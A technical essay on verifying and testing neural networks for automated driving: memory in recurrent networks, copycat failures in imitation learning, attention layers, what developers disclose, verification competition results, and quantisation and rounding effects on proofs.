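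It is easy to prove that an LSTM's memory stays bounded. Each step multiplies a cell entry by the forget gate and adds a number between −1 and 1. If the weighted sum that enters the forget gate never exceeds z, a cell entry that starts at zero stays between −(1 + eᶻ) and 1 + eᶻ. For z = 3, this limit is about 21, however long the drive lasts. Such a z exists whenever the inputs have fixed ranges, because every entry of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1.

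However, a bounded memory can hold a wrong value for an hour. Input-to-state stability is a stronger property than boundedness. It means that the effect of the starting state fades, after which the size of the inputs limits the size of the state. Fabio Bonassi and colleagues derived conditions on an LSTM's weights that guarantee this in 2020. A proof that shortens the history needs the incremental form of the property, which means that two copies of the network with different starting states converge whenever they receive the same inputs.

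A developer can measure a finished network's sensitivity instead of restricting its weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) computes an upper limit on this sensitivity, called a Lipschitz bound, by replacing the network's equations with looser ones that are easier to optimise. The method leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, but the bound may be too large to prove anything useful.

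### A fixed window in place of memory

None of the 2026 competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a recurrent network, though a few in the secondary track have no description yet and one of those might. The developers of α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV say their tools support recurrent networks, but the published competition results give no clear evidence of how well that support works. The competition has exposed errors in tools on ordinary networks, so an assessor should be cautious about recurrent-network code that nobody has tested in this way.

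The competition does include one task with data over time. Collins Aerospace supplied three convolutional networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will remain usable. Each receives a window of measurements from several sensors over successive time steps, with 400 to 800 numbers in total. The properties are of three kinds:

- Robustness: the estimate changes little when 2 to 16 of the inputs vary by 5 to 40 per cent.
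- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when certain inputs shift by 5 to 20 per cent.
- If-then rules: the estimate stays in a given range when the inputs lie in given ranges.

Seven tools settled all 62 tasks, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The tasks are fairly easy in one respect, because the robustness properties keep most inputs fixed. Even so, the result differs sharply from Lin and Hong's results on LSTMs, where splitting made it possible to verify only a fifth of the failed samples at seven time steps.

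A convolutional network that slides a filter along time uses the same weights at every step, as a recurrent network does, but it carries no state from one window to the next. A proof for all windows in a given set therefore applies at any moment of any drive, as long as the last few readings form a window in that set. There is no hidden state to specify, and a faulty reading no longer affects the output once it has left the window.

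The designer has to decide in advance how much history the network needs. If the window is too short, the network can't solve Prokhorov's task. A long window brings back some of the difficulty of unrolling, because each time step adds inputs and units. At 500 readings a second, the sideslip estimator's rate, a two-second window over eight signals has 8,000 inputs, ten times as many as the largest Collins network. Reading the sensors less often reduces this number but can miss short events. For a function that needs only the last second or so of slowly changing measurements, a convolutional network with a fixed window is currently much easier to verify than an LSTM.

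## What memory does to driving behaviour

Recurrent networks are hard to verify, which is a reason to leave out memory where a car doesn't need it. Memory helps with some driving tasks but also introduces errors. The most serious is that a network trained on recordings of human drivers can learn to repeat its last action.

### What one frame can't show

A detector that processes one frame at a time misses a pedestrian who has just walked behind a parked van. A recurrent network can keep information about her in its hidden state and use it to estimate her position, but the estimate gets worse with time. If she was walking at 1.4 m/s, 1.5 seconds later she may be 2.1 metres further on or, if she stopped, in the same place. The network therefore has to keep representing her as present while increasing the uncertainty in her position.

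Estimating speed from images also takes more than one frame. If a network measures the distance to the car ahead with an error of up to 0.2 metres, two measurements 0.1 seconds apart give the closing speed with an error of up to 4 m/s. Measurements one second apart reduce this to 0.4 m/s, but they give the average over that second. If the car ahead braked at 8 m/s² throughout, the closing speed at the end of that second is 4 m/s above the average. A recurrent network can learn a compromise between noise and delay. Radar measures closing speed directly, so a car with radar needs memory less for this.

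Memory can also steady flickering detections, as in the earlier smoothing example, again at the price of a delay.

### Lane keeping on a real car

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues steered a car with a recurrent controller of only 19 units. Convolutional layers condense each camera image into 32 numbers, and the 19 units turn these into a steering command through 253 connections. The wiring imitates the nervous system of a roundworm, and each unit reacts faster or slower depending on its inputs.

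Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, his doctoral thesis, gives details of the comparison. The rivals were an LSTM, a continuous-time recurrent network, and a single-frame convolutional network adapted from PilotNet. The table shows how far each network's output differed from the human driver's path on recordings, as a squared error:

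| Network | Parameters | Error, public roads | Error, test track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, single frame | 5,068,900 | 4.28 | 6.44 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 104,317 | 3.17 | 3.70 |
| Continuous-time recurrent, 64 units | 85,693 | 3.43 | 4.62 |
| 19-unit controller | 80,485 | 3.22 | 5.09 |

The single-frame network did worst in both columns, which suggests that memory helps. But the public-road errors varied more between the ten parts of the data than between these networks. Another recurrent network, built from gated recurrent units, did worse than the single-frame network on public roads, with an error of 5.06.

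The networks then steered a Toyota Prius around a private track at a constant 16 km/h. Hasani added random noise to the camera images, with a typical size of up to 0.55 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A crash was counted whenever the safety driver had to steer the car back onto the road. As the noise increased, the 19-unit controller was the most resistant to crashes. The LSTM had the lowest error on the recordings but did not drive properly under noise, so the errors on recordings did not predict which network would drive best.

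Hasani's explanation is that people steer by what they saw in the last few seconds, while an LSTM can pick up accidental patterns over longer periods. The experiment doesn't establish this. He trained the recurrent networks on sequences of 16 frames, about half a second, so the LSTM could not have learned patterns longer than that. He also trained the convolutional layers of the 19-unit controller with a learning rate 20 times lower than the LSTM's, which may have affected how they responded to noise.

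*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) later simulated the same task with 19 units in every recurrent network. Under noise, attention shifted least in networks with a newer version of the adjustable units, so the type of unit seems to matter as well as the network's size. However, stable attention doesn't prove that a network keeps the car on the road.

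The track test also favours memory, because averaging over 16 frames reduces noise that is independent from frame to frame to a quarter. Averaging would not reduce the effect of lasting fog. The networks only steered, so the test couldn't show whether they would brake for a pedestrian or start again at a green light.

### How a network learns to copy

Like PilotNet, the lane-keeping networks learned by imitation, from recordings of human drivers. Suppose such a network also controls the throttle and receives the car's speed as an input. One recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds, at 10 frames a second:

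1. The driver keeps the car still for 299 frames and presses the throttle in the 300th.
2. The rule "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is right in 299 of these 300 frames, so training soon finds it. Looking at the traffic light would correct only one more frame, which gives training little reason to use the light.
3. In a test on other recordings, a human driver pulls away at the green light. One frame later the speed is above zero, and the network's output is right again. The test counts one error in 300 frames.
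4. On the road, the speed depends on the network's own output. The speed is zero, so the network doesn't accelerate, and the speed stays at zero. The car remains at the light after it has turned green.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found this behaviour in a simulator and called it the inertia problem. Their network had no recurrence and received a single image and the current speed, but the speed alone reveals much about what the car was doing a moment earlier. Removing the speed input was not a good solution because the network then couldn't learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed.

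Copying is more dangerous when the car is moving. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who appears in front of the car. The human driver brakes as soon as he sees her, but a copying network tends to brake late or not at all.

Collecting more ordinary driving doesn't help much, because the share of frames in which the driver changes action stays the same. Codevilla and colleagues found that performance can even fall with more data, because common situations increasingly outweigh rare ones.

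### Better predictions, worse driving

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the problem as a confusion of cause and effect. If the camera can see the brake light on the dashboard, a network can learn to brake only when that light is on. This matches the recordings, since the light comes on whenever the driver brakes. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never has a reason to start.

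They tested the idea by adding the previous action to the inputs of networks that played simple video games and solved control tasks. In the game Pong, the extra information made the network better at predicting the expert's moves on unseen recordings but worse at playing. They also cite an experiment from another team, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions:

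| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted better but drove worse on every measure. The collision counts varied widely (by 5.72 with the history and 2.55 without), so the exact ratio between them means little.

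*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) cites six earlier works in which networks with a history did worse than networks that saw only the present. It adds that a history can improve driving, but often by less than it would if the network didn't copy earlier actions. Hasani's LSTM also predicted well but drove poorly, though his experiment doesn't show whether copying was the cause.

### Remedies for copying

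The simplest remedy is to hide past actions from the network during part of the training. According to de Haan and colleagues, the developers of Waymo's ChauffeurNet randomly removed inputs that might reveal those actions. If half of the training examples lack the car's past motion, for instance, the network has to predict the driver's action another way in those examples, though it can still copy past actions in the other half.

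De Haan and colleagues instead search for the inputs that the expert uses. With three inputs (traffic light, speed and brake light), each either kept or hidden, there are 2³ = 8 combinations. They train one network on randomly chosen combinations, then let it drive with different ones and keep the one with which it drives best. Alternatively, they ask an expert what to do in situations where different combinations lead the network to different actions. Their method did significantly better than random removal in their experiments. But each input must stand for one thing, which pixels don't, and trial drives with bad combinations are safe only in a simulator.

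Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the image layers to estimate speed. To do this, the layers have to pick up visual cues such as traffic lights and free road ahead, which the controller can also use. This reduces the network's dependence on the speed input but does not remove it.

Another option is to change the training objective. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* gives more weight to the moments when the expert changes action. In the traffic light example, a weight of 100 raises the starting frame's share of the total weight from 0.3 to 25 per cent. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* trains the memory to predict the change from the last action to the next, so repeating the last action no longer gives the answer.

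*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses two networks. The first chooses actions, and the second is trained to recover the previous action from the first network's internal values. Training also makes that recovery harder while preserving the information the first network needs to choose its next action. This method greatly reduced the copying of previous actions on six standard control tasks, but the gain with camera images was not yet significant.

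In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose a method in which the engineer chooses how each demonstration starts. If the engineer sets the starting speed at random, the driver's earlier actions can't have caused it, so any link between that speed and the driver's action shows that the driver reacts to speed. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on a pole balanced on a cart and a simple robot arm, not on a car.

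None of these remedies guarantees that a network has stopped copying, and there is little evidence that they work for driving from camera images on real roads. A carmaker still has to test for copying after applying a remedy.

### Stale state, warm-up and resets

A hidden state is stale if it describes a scene that no longer exists. If the camera freezes for two seconds while the car is moving at 20 m/s, the car travels 40 metres, but the hidden state still places every object where it was before the fault.

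The choice of how long to remember has a similar cost. Take a slower version of the earlier smoothing unit, which computes

hₜ = 0.98 hₜ₋₁ + 0.02 xₜ

from a detector's score xₜ. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0, h stays above the threshold of 0.5 for 29 frames, or about a second at 30 frames per second. This is useful if the pedestrian is behind a van, but wrong if she has left the road. The detector outputs zero in both cases, so a better choice of the number 0.98 can't tell them apart. The network needs other evidence, such as the presence of the van.

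After a restart, the unit has to warm up. If h starts at zero and a pedestrian in plain view gives a steady score of 0.9, h takes 41 frames to pass 0.5. At 50 km/h, the car covers 19 metres in that time. At the start of a trip, the car can wait for the network to warm up before giving it control, but after a restart at speed, the car needs a backup.

Never resetting the network is also risky, because the hidden state can drift to values that never occurred in training. Hasani's networks started every training sequence from a hidden state of zero and ran for 16 frames, whereas a ten-minute drive has 18,000. He therefore limited the state values of the LSTM and the continuous-time network to between −5 and 5, but this doesn't correct a wrong memory. The stability conditions described earlier would at least ensure that an old error fades.

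Engineers have to decide which events trigger a reset. A gap in the camera data is a good reason to reset, because it leaves most of the memory out of date. Resetting at fixed intervals removes old errors but can also erase the memory of a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Running two copies of the recurrent layers with staggered resets avoids a gap in operation, since one copy can rebuild its memory while the other controls the car. This requires extra computation but limits how much history a proof has to cover.

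### Testing sequences in a closed loop

Single test images don't reveal these faults. To measure warm-up, a tester can start the network at many points in a recording and time how long its output takes to match that of a copy run from the beginning. To test for stale state, she can freeze the image or cut two seconds from the recording. To test the reset rule, she can trigger a reset while a pedestrian is hidden. These tests need many recordings because each sequence counts as at most one independent test. A thousand ten-second sequences at 30 frames per second therefore provide at most 1,000 independent tests, even though they contain 300,000 frames.

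Copying shows up only in a closed loop, which the NoCrash benchmark by Codevilla and colleagues provides in a simulator. A run succeeds only if the car reaches its goal within a time limit and without a collision, so a car that waits forever at a green light fails. Running a red light doesn't end a run unless it leads to a collision, so the benchmark counts such violations separately.

Testers can still use recordings for a quick first check. They can take an image of a stationary car at a red light, change the light to green and leave the speed input at zero. If the output doesn't change, the network probably isn't using the light. They can also score the network only on frames where the driver's action changed, because a network that always copies the previous action gets all of these wrong.

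### What a fixed window changes

A network without recurrence can instead receive the last second of frames at every step. As with the sensor windows described earlier, a bad frame stops affecting the output once it leaves the window. Warm-up takes at most a second, and there is no recurrent state to reset. But the network loses all information about a pedestrian who stays behind the van for 1.5 seconds.

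A network with a fixed window can still copy past actions. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* reports that networks commonly infer these actions from a series of observations, even when the actions are not among the inputs. Shortening the window doesn't reliably prevent this, because two frames are enough to show whether the car is moving, and a single frame can show the brake light on the dashboard. A network with a fixed window therefore needs closed-loop tests as much as a recurrent one does.

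To keep track of the hidden pedestrian, a single-frame detector can pass its results to conventional tracking software, which stores each person's position, speed and time of last sighting. These entries can also be out of date, but an assessor can see how old each one is.

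## Attention layers and mixed architectures

A fully connected or convolutional layer applies the same weights to every input, while an attention layer computes some of its weights from the input. Transformers, which are built mainly from attention layers, now do much of the perception and prediction in automated driving. Many still contain convolutional layers, and some carry information from frame to frame as a recurrent network does.

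### Weights computed from the input

An attention layer receives a list of items, such as patches of an image or the road users near the car. A list of numbers xᵢ describes each item. The layer multiplies xᵢ by three trained matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and then computes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the number of entries in a query. The score sᵢⱼ is high when the query of item i matches the key of item j. The second line is the softmax function, which also turns class scores into confidences. It makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so the output yᵢ is a weighted average of the values.

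Suppose the items are a car, a cyclist and a parked van, and queries and keys have one entry each. The car's query is 1, and the keys are 0 for the car, 2 for the cyclist and 0 for the van. The cyclist then gets a weight of 0.79, and the car and van split the rest equally. If the cyclist's value is 1 and the other values are 0, the car's output is 0.79. If the cyclist turns into a side street and her key drops to 0, all three weights become one third and the output falls to 0.33, although the trained matrices haven't changed.

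A transformer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. After each attention layer, a small fully connected network processes each item separately.

### Road users and several cameras

Attention suits lists of road users because the same matrices work for five road users or fifty, and the order of the list doesn't matter. A fully connected network with one slot per road user would have to learn separately how to interpret a cyclist in the first slot and a cyclist in the fourth.

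Relating road users to each other also prevents contradictory predictions. Suppose two cars approach a narrow gap from opposite sides, and each goes first half the time. If a network predicts each car separately, it gives a 25 per cent probability that both enter the gap at the same time. A joint prediction can bring it close to zero.

Attention can combine the images from several cameras into a single view from above. The network divides the ground around the car into cells and gives each cell a query, while the keys and values come from all the camera images. If a pedestrian is half in the front camera's image and half in the side camera's, the cell where she is standing can combine information from both. A convolutional filter can't easily do this, because it combines neighbouring pixels of one image, and points that are close together on the road may lie at opposite edges of different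 images.

The computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the number of items. An image of 1280 × 720 pixels contains 3,600 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so each head computes about 13 million attention weights. Doubling the image's width and height raises this to 207 million, 16 times as many, whereas the computation in a convolutional layer only quadruples.

Attention layers also lack the fixed local connections of convolution. In the first layer of a convolutional network, a changed pixel affects only nearby units, but it can affect every output of a single attention layer. The architecture also does less to handle shifts, because moving the image by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. The network has to learn to handle nearby details and shifts from its training images.

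### Where convolution and recurrence remain

BEVFormer, a research network from 2022, combines convolutional and attention layers. A convolutional network first condenses each of six camera images into features. Attention layers then use these features to fill a grid of 200 × 200 cells that represents the scene from above. With 3,600 patches per camera, connecting every cell to every patch would require 864 million attention weights per head. BEVFormer instead uses the known camera positions to work out where each cell could appear in the images, and connects the cell only to a few points near those locations.

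BEVFormer also feeds the grid from the previous moment into the next computation. That grid is a hidden state, even though people usually describe the network as a transformer. The grid can become stale when a camera freezes, and it has to be built up again after a restart. An assessor therefore has to check what a network carries from one frame to the next, regardless of what type of network it is called.

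The state-space layers mentioned earlier are another form of recurrence. In the simplest version,

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

with fixed matrices A, B and C. Because the update is linear, the output can also be written as a sum over past inputs:

yₜ = CB xₜ + CAB xₜ₋₁ + CA²B xₜ₋₂ + …

This is a convolution along time, so a computer can process a whole training sequence at once, which an LSTM does not allow. For example, if the three matrices are the single numbers A = 0.9 and B = C = 1, the filter is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. In the car, the layer runs step by step and stores only h, however long the trip lasts, whereas attention must store keys and values for every past frame it uses.

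A fixed linear update is also easy to bound, as in the earlier example of a recurrent unit with a weight of 0.9. Newer state-space layers, such as those in Mamba from 2023, compute parts of the update from the current input so that the network can retain some inputs and discard others. This makes them more capable but harder to verify, because the update multiplies two varying quantities, as LSTM gates do.

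### What developers disclose

Openpilot, open-source driver assistance from comma.ai that owners add to their own cars, has one of the more detailed public descriptions among current driving systems. According to *openpilot 0.11*, its vision network is a FastViT, a hybrid that applies convolution to the finer image grids and attention only to the coarsest. A small transformer computes the driving actions from the last two seconds at five frames a second, so its memory is a fixed window of ten frames. An earlier version of openpilot used a convolutional network instead of the FastViT.

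The vision network also predicts lane lines, road edges and the car ahead. A fallback function uses the prediction of the car ahead, but openpilot only displays the lane lines and road edges. Correct lane lines on the screen are therefore no evidence that the steering is correct.

comma.ai trained the driving transformer in a simulator that is itself a transformer, with two billion parameters. The simulator learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving video, nearly five years' worth. During training, the policy's own actions determine which frames come next, so the car's past motion no longer always comes from a human driver. This should reduce the copying of past actions, though the release notes report no test for it. Earlier openpilot networks learned to exploit errors in hand-written simulators. comma.ai expects that a policy smaller than the learned simulator won't do this, but it gives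 no proof.

Waymo, which operates robotaxis, describes its system in broader terms. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) names two parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, laser and radar data over time and outputs objects and other features for fast decisions.
- A vision-language model, a large transformer that processes images and text, interprets complex scenes.

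Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, adds a third part, a decoder that outputs driving actions and predictions for other road users. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk about Waymo's work, Vanhoucke says that the prediction of several road users has an architecture similar to that of a large language model, which suggests that it uses attention layers. The description of the encoder does not specify its layer types, although fast reactions depend on the encoder.

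Waymo (2026) says that vision-language models are "too slow for real-time control" and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own, so its cars use them only for high-level hints. An earlier research network, EMMA, mapped camera data directly to planned paths and object detections. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's researchers found EMMA was also weak at spatial reasoning and required a lot of computation.

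Other companies rely more heavily on a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developing end-to-end networks. In the same article, Waymo claims that purely end-to-end systems don't meet its safety requirements at the scale it operates. Waymo competes with these companies, so its claim needs independent supporting data.

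The term "end-to-end" also doesn't specify which layers a network contains. In 2021 Tesla publicly described using convolutional networks for the individual cameras, attention to combine their images, and a recurrent module for memory. That description is too old to show what Tesla's cars use now.

NVIDIA offers its Alpamayo models for carmakers to build on. According to NVIDIA's promotional page *Which AV Platforms Let An OEM Support Multiple AV Partners* (2026), the models have 10 billion parameters, about 40,000 times as many as PilotNet. They produce a chain of reasoning that is supposed to connect the camera images with the planned path. Even if this reasoning is plausible, it may not have determined the path, so an assessor still has to test the driving.

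### Why attention is harder to prove

The proof methods for ReLU networks rely on the network being piecewise linear. Attention is not piecewise linear because it twice multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. It multiplies a query by a key to get a score, then multiplies the resulting softmax weight by a value. As with LSTM gates, splitting into cases never makes these operations linear.

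Simple bounds also ignore the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose two road users have values between 9 and 11, and their scores differ by at most 1. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A verifier that treats the weights as unrelated concludes that the output lies between 4.8 and 16.1. But the output is a weighted average of the two values, so it must lie between 9 and 11. A good verifier for transformers has to take the sum of the weights into account.

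This averaging limits the size of the output, but not how suddenly it can change. With a query of 100 and keys of 1 and 1.1, the second item gets 99.995 per cent of the weight. If its key falls to 0.9, nearly all the weight moves to the first item. Larger queries make the switch sharper. In 2021 Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz bound when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values are limited, so a given image network does have a bound, but it may be too large to be useful.

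Most transformers use layer normalisation, which further complicates verification. It divides the numbers describing an item by a measure of their spread, and both depend on the input, so the verifier also has to bound a quotient.

### The vision-transformer benchmark

The 2026 verification competition included two vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. The developers of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proposed both. To make proofs feasible, they kept the networks small and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training.

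| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Radius used in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The proposers trained both networks on images altered by an attack, and for the second they also gave interval bounds a small weight in the training. Each of the 200 tasks asks whether the classification stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255. The proposers left out images for which an attack found a counterexample or a simple bound calculation gave a proof. The time limit was 100 seconds per task, and Ladner and colleagues report these results:

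| Tool | Properties proved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's perfect score needs independent confirmation. No tool found a counterexample to any of these properties, so under the competition's rules a program that answered "proved" every time, without any analysis, would also have scored 200. The proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and on the convolutional CIFAR-100 networks it settled only 49 of 200 tasks, while the winner settled 160. ACT's transformer results may still be correct, but a carmaker shouldn't rely on them without checkable proofs.

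The winner left 77 tasks undecided on the transformers and 40 on the convolutional CIFAR-100 networks, with the same number of inputs and the same time limit. The transformers have only about 70,000 parameters, while the convolutional networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million. The training and the selection of images also differ, so attention may not account for the whole gap. A transformer for a car would be far harder to verify, because a single 1280 × 720 image has 3,600 patches rather than the 4 or 16 used here.

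### Measured robustness

Early comparisons often found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but many used networks that differed in size or training. In 2021 Yutong Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million parameters, with a transformer with 22 million, and trained both on the same data. When they also used the transformer's training methods for ResNet-50, it resisted deliberately altered images about as well as the transformer did. The transformer still did better on corrupted and unusual images, and from their experiments they attributed most of this advantage to attention itself.

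That advantage may not hold against newer convolutional networks. In 2022 Francesco Pinto, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania found that convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt could match the best transformers of the time, with no clear winner overall. Both types of network also relied too much on texture and background. In the shift tests by Shifman and Weiss, ConvNeXt and the attention-based DINOv2 changed their answers at nearly the same rate, although their training data differed.

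These studies mostly tested classifiers on everyday photographs, so they provide little evidence of how a detector would perform in fog or at night. A carmaker choosing between the two kinds would learn more from training both on the same road images and testing them in the same bad conditions than from any general ranking. Robustness alone is a weak reason to prefer attention for a single camera. The case for attention is stronger when the task requires combining images from several cameras or relating many road users to one another.

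## Running time, number precision and hardware faults

Developers usually test and verify a network on their own computers. In the car, the network runs on a smaller computer that it shares with other programs, often with less precise numbers, and the hardware occasionally makes errors. The test and verification results may therefore not hold in the car.

### The same work for every image

A correct braking command can still come too late, since a car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second. Engineers therefore need to know the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take for any input. The average is not enough, because rare delays hardly change it. A detector that usually takes 20 milliseconds but needs 60 for one frame in 10,000 will be delayed about 11 times an hour at 30 frames a second.

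A fully connected or convolutional network does the same multiplications and additions for every input, whether it shows an empty road or a crowded crossing. A recurrent network does the same work at every time step. This makes their running time easier to predict than that of conventional software, in which the data often determines which steps run and how many times they repeat. Prokhorov's example of a small recurrent network, with ten recurrent units and one input, needs 120 multiplications per step. Running it once per firing in a twelve-cylinder engine with 600 firings a second takes 72,000 multiplications a second.

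Some designs give up this regularity to save time. A network with early exits stops after a few layers if its confidence is already high, but in the worst case it still runs every layer. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, so their running time depends on the image, because ReLU produces more zeros for some images than for others.

A network's running time can vary even when its number of operations is fixed, because it shares the computer's memory with other programs. VGG-16's 138 million parameters take up 552 megabytes at four bytes each. Reading them all 30 times a second uses 16.6 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the network slows down when another program needs the memory too. Large fully connected layers slow down most because they use each weight only once per frame, while a convolutional layer can load a few weights and reuse them at every position.

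Several networks may also share one graphics processor. If the lane network has just started when a new image reaches the pedestrian detector, the detector may have to wait. Engineers can set a fixed schedule and measure the delays under full load, but the longest delay they measure may not be the longest possible.

Detectors often produce several overlapping boxes for one pedestrian, so after the network runs, a program compares the boxes and keeps the best. The running time of this step depends on the scene. Comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons for 20 boxes, but 356,590 for all 845 boxes of the reduced YOLO detector described earlier. Keeping only the 100 highest-scoring boxes limits the work to 4,950 comparisons, though in a dense crowd this can discard every box for a real pedestrian.

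### Eight-bit integers

Quantisation replaces a network's usual 32-bit numbers with small integers, which take less memory and suit cheaper hardware. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, describe a simple version. With 8 bits, 4 of them for the fraction, each integer stands for a multiple of 1/16. The unit from the first section, with an output of 0.87, then becomes:

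| | Original numbers | Integers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | 3, 5, 14 |
| Inputs | 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | 8, 10, 2 |
| Bias | 0.5 | 8 |

The products add up to 3 · 8 + 5 · 10 + 14 · 2 = 102. Both factors of each product are stored at 16 times their real values, so the computer divides the sum by 16 and drops the fraction, which leaves 6. Adding the bias gives 14, which stands for 14/16 = 0.875. With 6 bits, 2 of them for the fraction, the same unit outputs 0.75. If a specification requires at least 0.8 for this input, the original and the 8-bit version meet it, but the 6-bit version does not.

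Using more bits doesn't always help. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. If the network's decision depends on whether the value exceeds 0.3, only rounding to two fractional bits gives the wrong decision.

Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often quantisation invalidates a proof. They trained a fully connected network to read handwritten digits and checked 244 images, allowing each pixel to change by one or two brightness levels out of 255. The original network classified 94.7 per cent of the images correctly. The third column shows the share of all images for which a robustness property held for the original network but not for the quantised one:

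| Bits | Accuracy | Property lost | Median time for an exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 8 hours 58 minutes |

At 6 bits, accuracy also fell sharply, so ordinary testing would have revealed much of the damage. At 10 bits, the quantised network was slightly more accurate than the original, but one image still lost its guarantee. An accuracy test therefore can't show that a proof still holds after quantisation.

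The last column shows why engineers might prefer to verify the original network. An exact check of the quantized network has to model every rounding step, and the time roughly doubled with each added bit. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is probably harder than verifying ordinary ReLU networks, which is NP-complete. The paper also presents a method several orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools.

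Another option is to bound the difference between the original network and its quantised version, as *QEBVerif* (2022) does. Suppose the original network has been proven to score "pedestrian" at least 0.5 points above every other class for all images in a set. If quantisation changes each score by at most 0.2 on those images, the lead is still at least 0.1.

A recurrent network reuses its weights at every step, so an error from rounding a weight affects every step. The slow smoothing unit from the section on memory computes 0.98 hₜ₋₁ + 0.02 xₜ. Rounded to multiples of 1/16, its weights become 1 and 0, so the unit keeps its starting value whatever the detector outputs. Common tools avoid this extreme case by choosing a separate scale for each layer. If the integer 127 stands for 0.98, the other weight still rounds from 0.02 to about 0.023, and a steady score of 0.9 makes the unit settle at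 about 1.04 instead of 0.9.

### Proofs and rounding

Networks that keep their 32-bit floating-point numbers also round their results. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Different convolution programs add their products in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different computers.

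Most verifiers analyse the network as if it calculated exactly. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to find counterexamples to properties that the verifier MIPVerify had declared true:

1. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove that the network was robust around it.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted variation that came closest to changing the answer.
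3. They altered its pixels at random by tiny amounts, up to 0.0000002 at a time, until rounding errors tipped the answer.

They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing convolution and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The fastest method, which rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the successes. A proof may therefore no longer hold if a carmaker switches to a faster software library.

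Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of robustness, so the failure rate of one in four doesn't apply to ordinary photographs. The largest lead their search overcame was 0.00032 points. Requiring a larger lead is a sensible precaution, but no fixed lead is safe for every network, because multiplying all the scores by a large number also multiplies the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard designed such a network, and it misled the verifier CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds. A carmaker that accepts networks from suppliers it doesn't trust would have to consider networks designed to mislead the verifier.

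A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It must also allow for rounding errors in the car, which depend on the car's software and chip. Integer sums are exact in any order as long as they don't overflow, so using a quantised network removes this uncertainty, though the network takes longer to verify.

The 2026 verification competition allowed a rounding tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs of counterexamples, but the inputs had to meet their conditions exactly. Earlier editions also allowed a small tolerance on the input conditions, which enlarged the set of permitted inputs and could make a true property false. In 2026 the organisers computed the outputs with one fixed version of a reference program.

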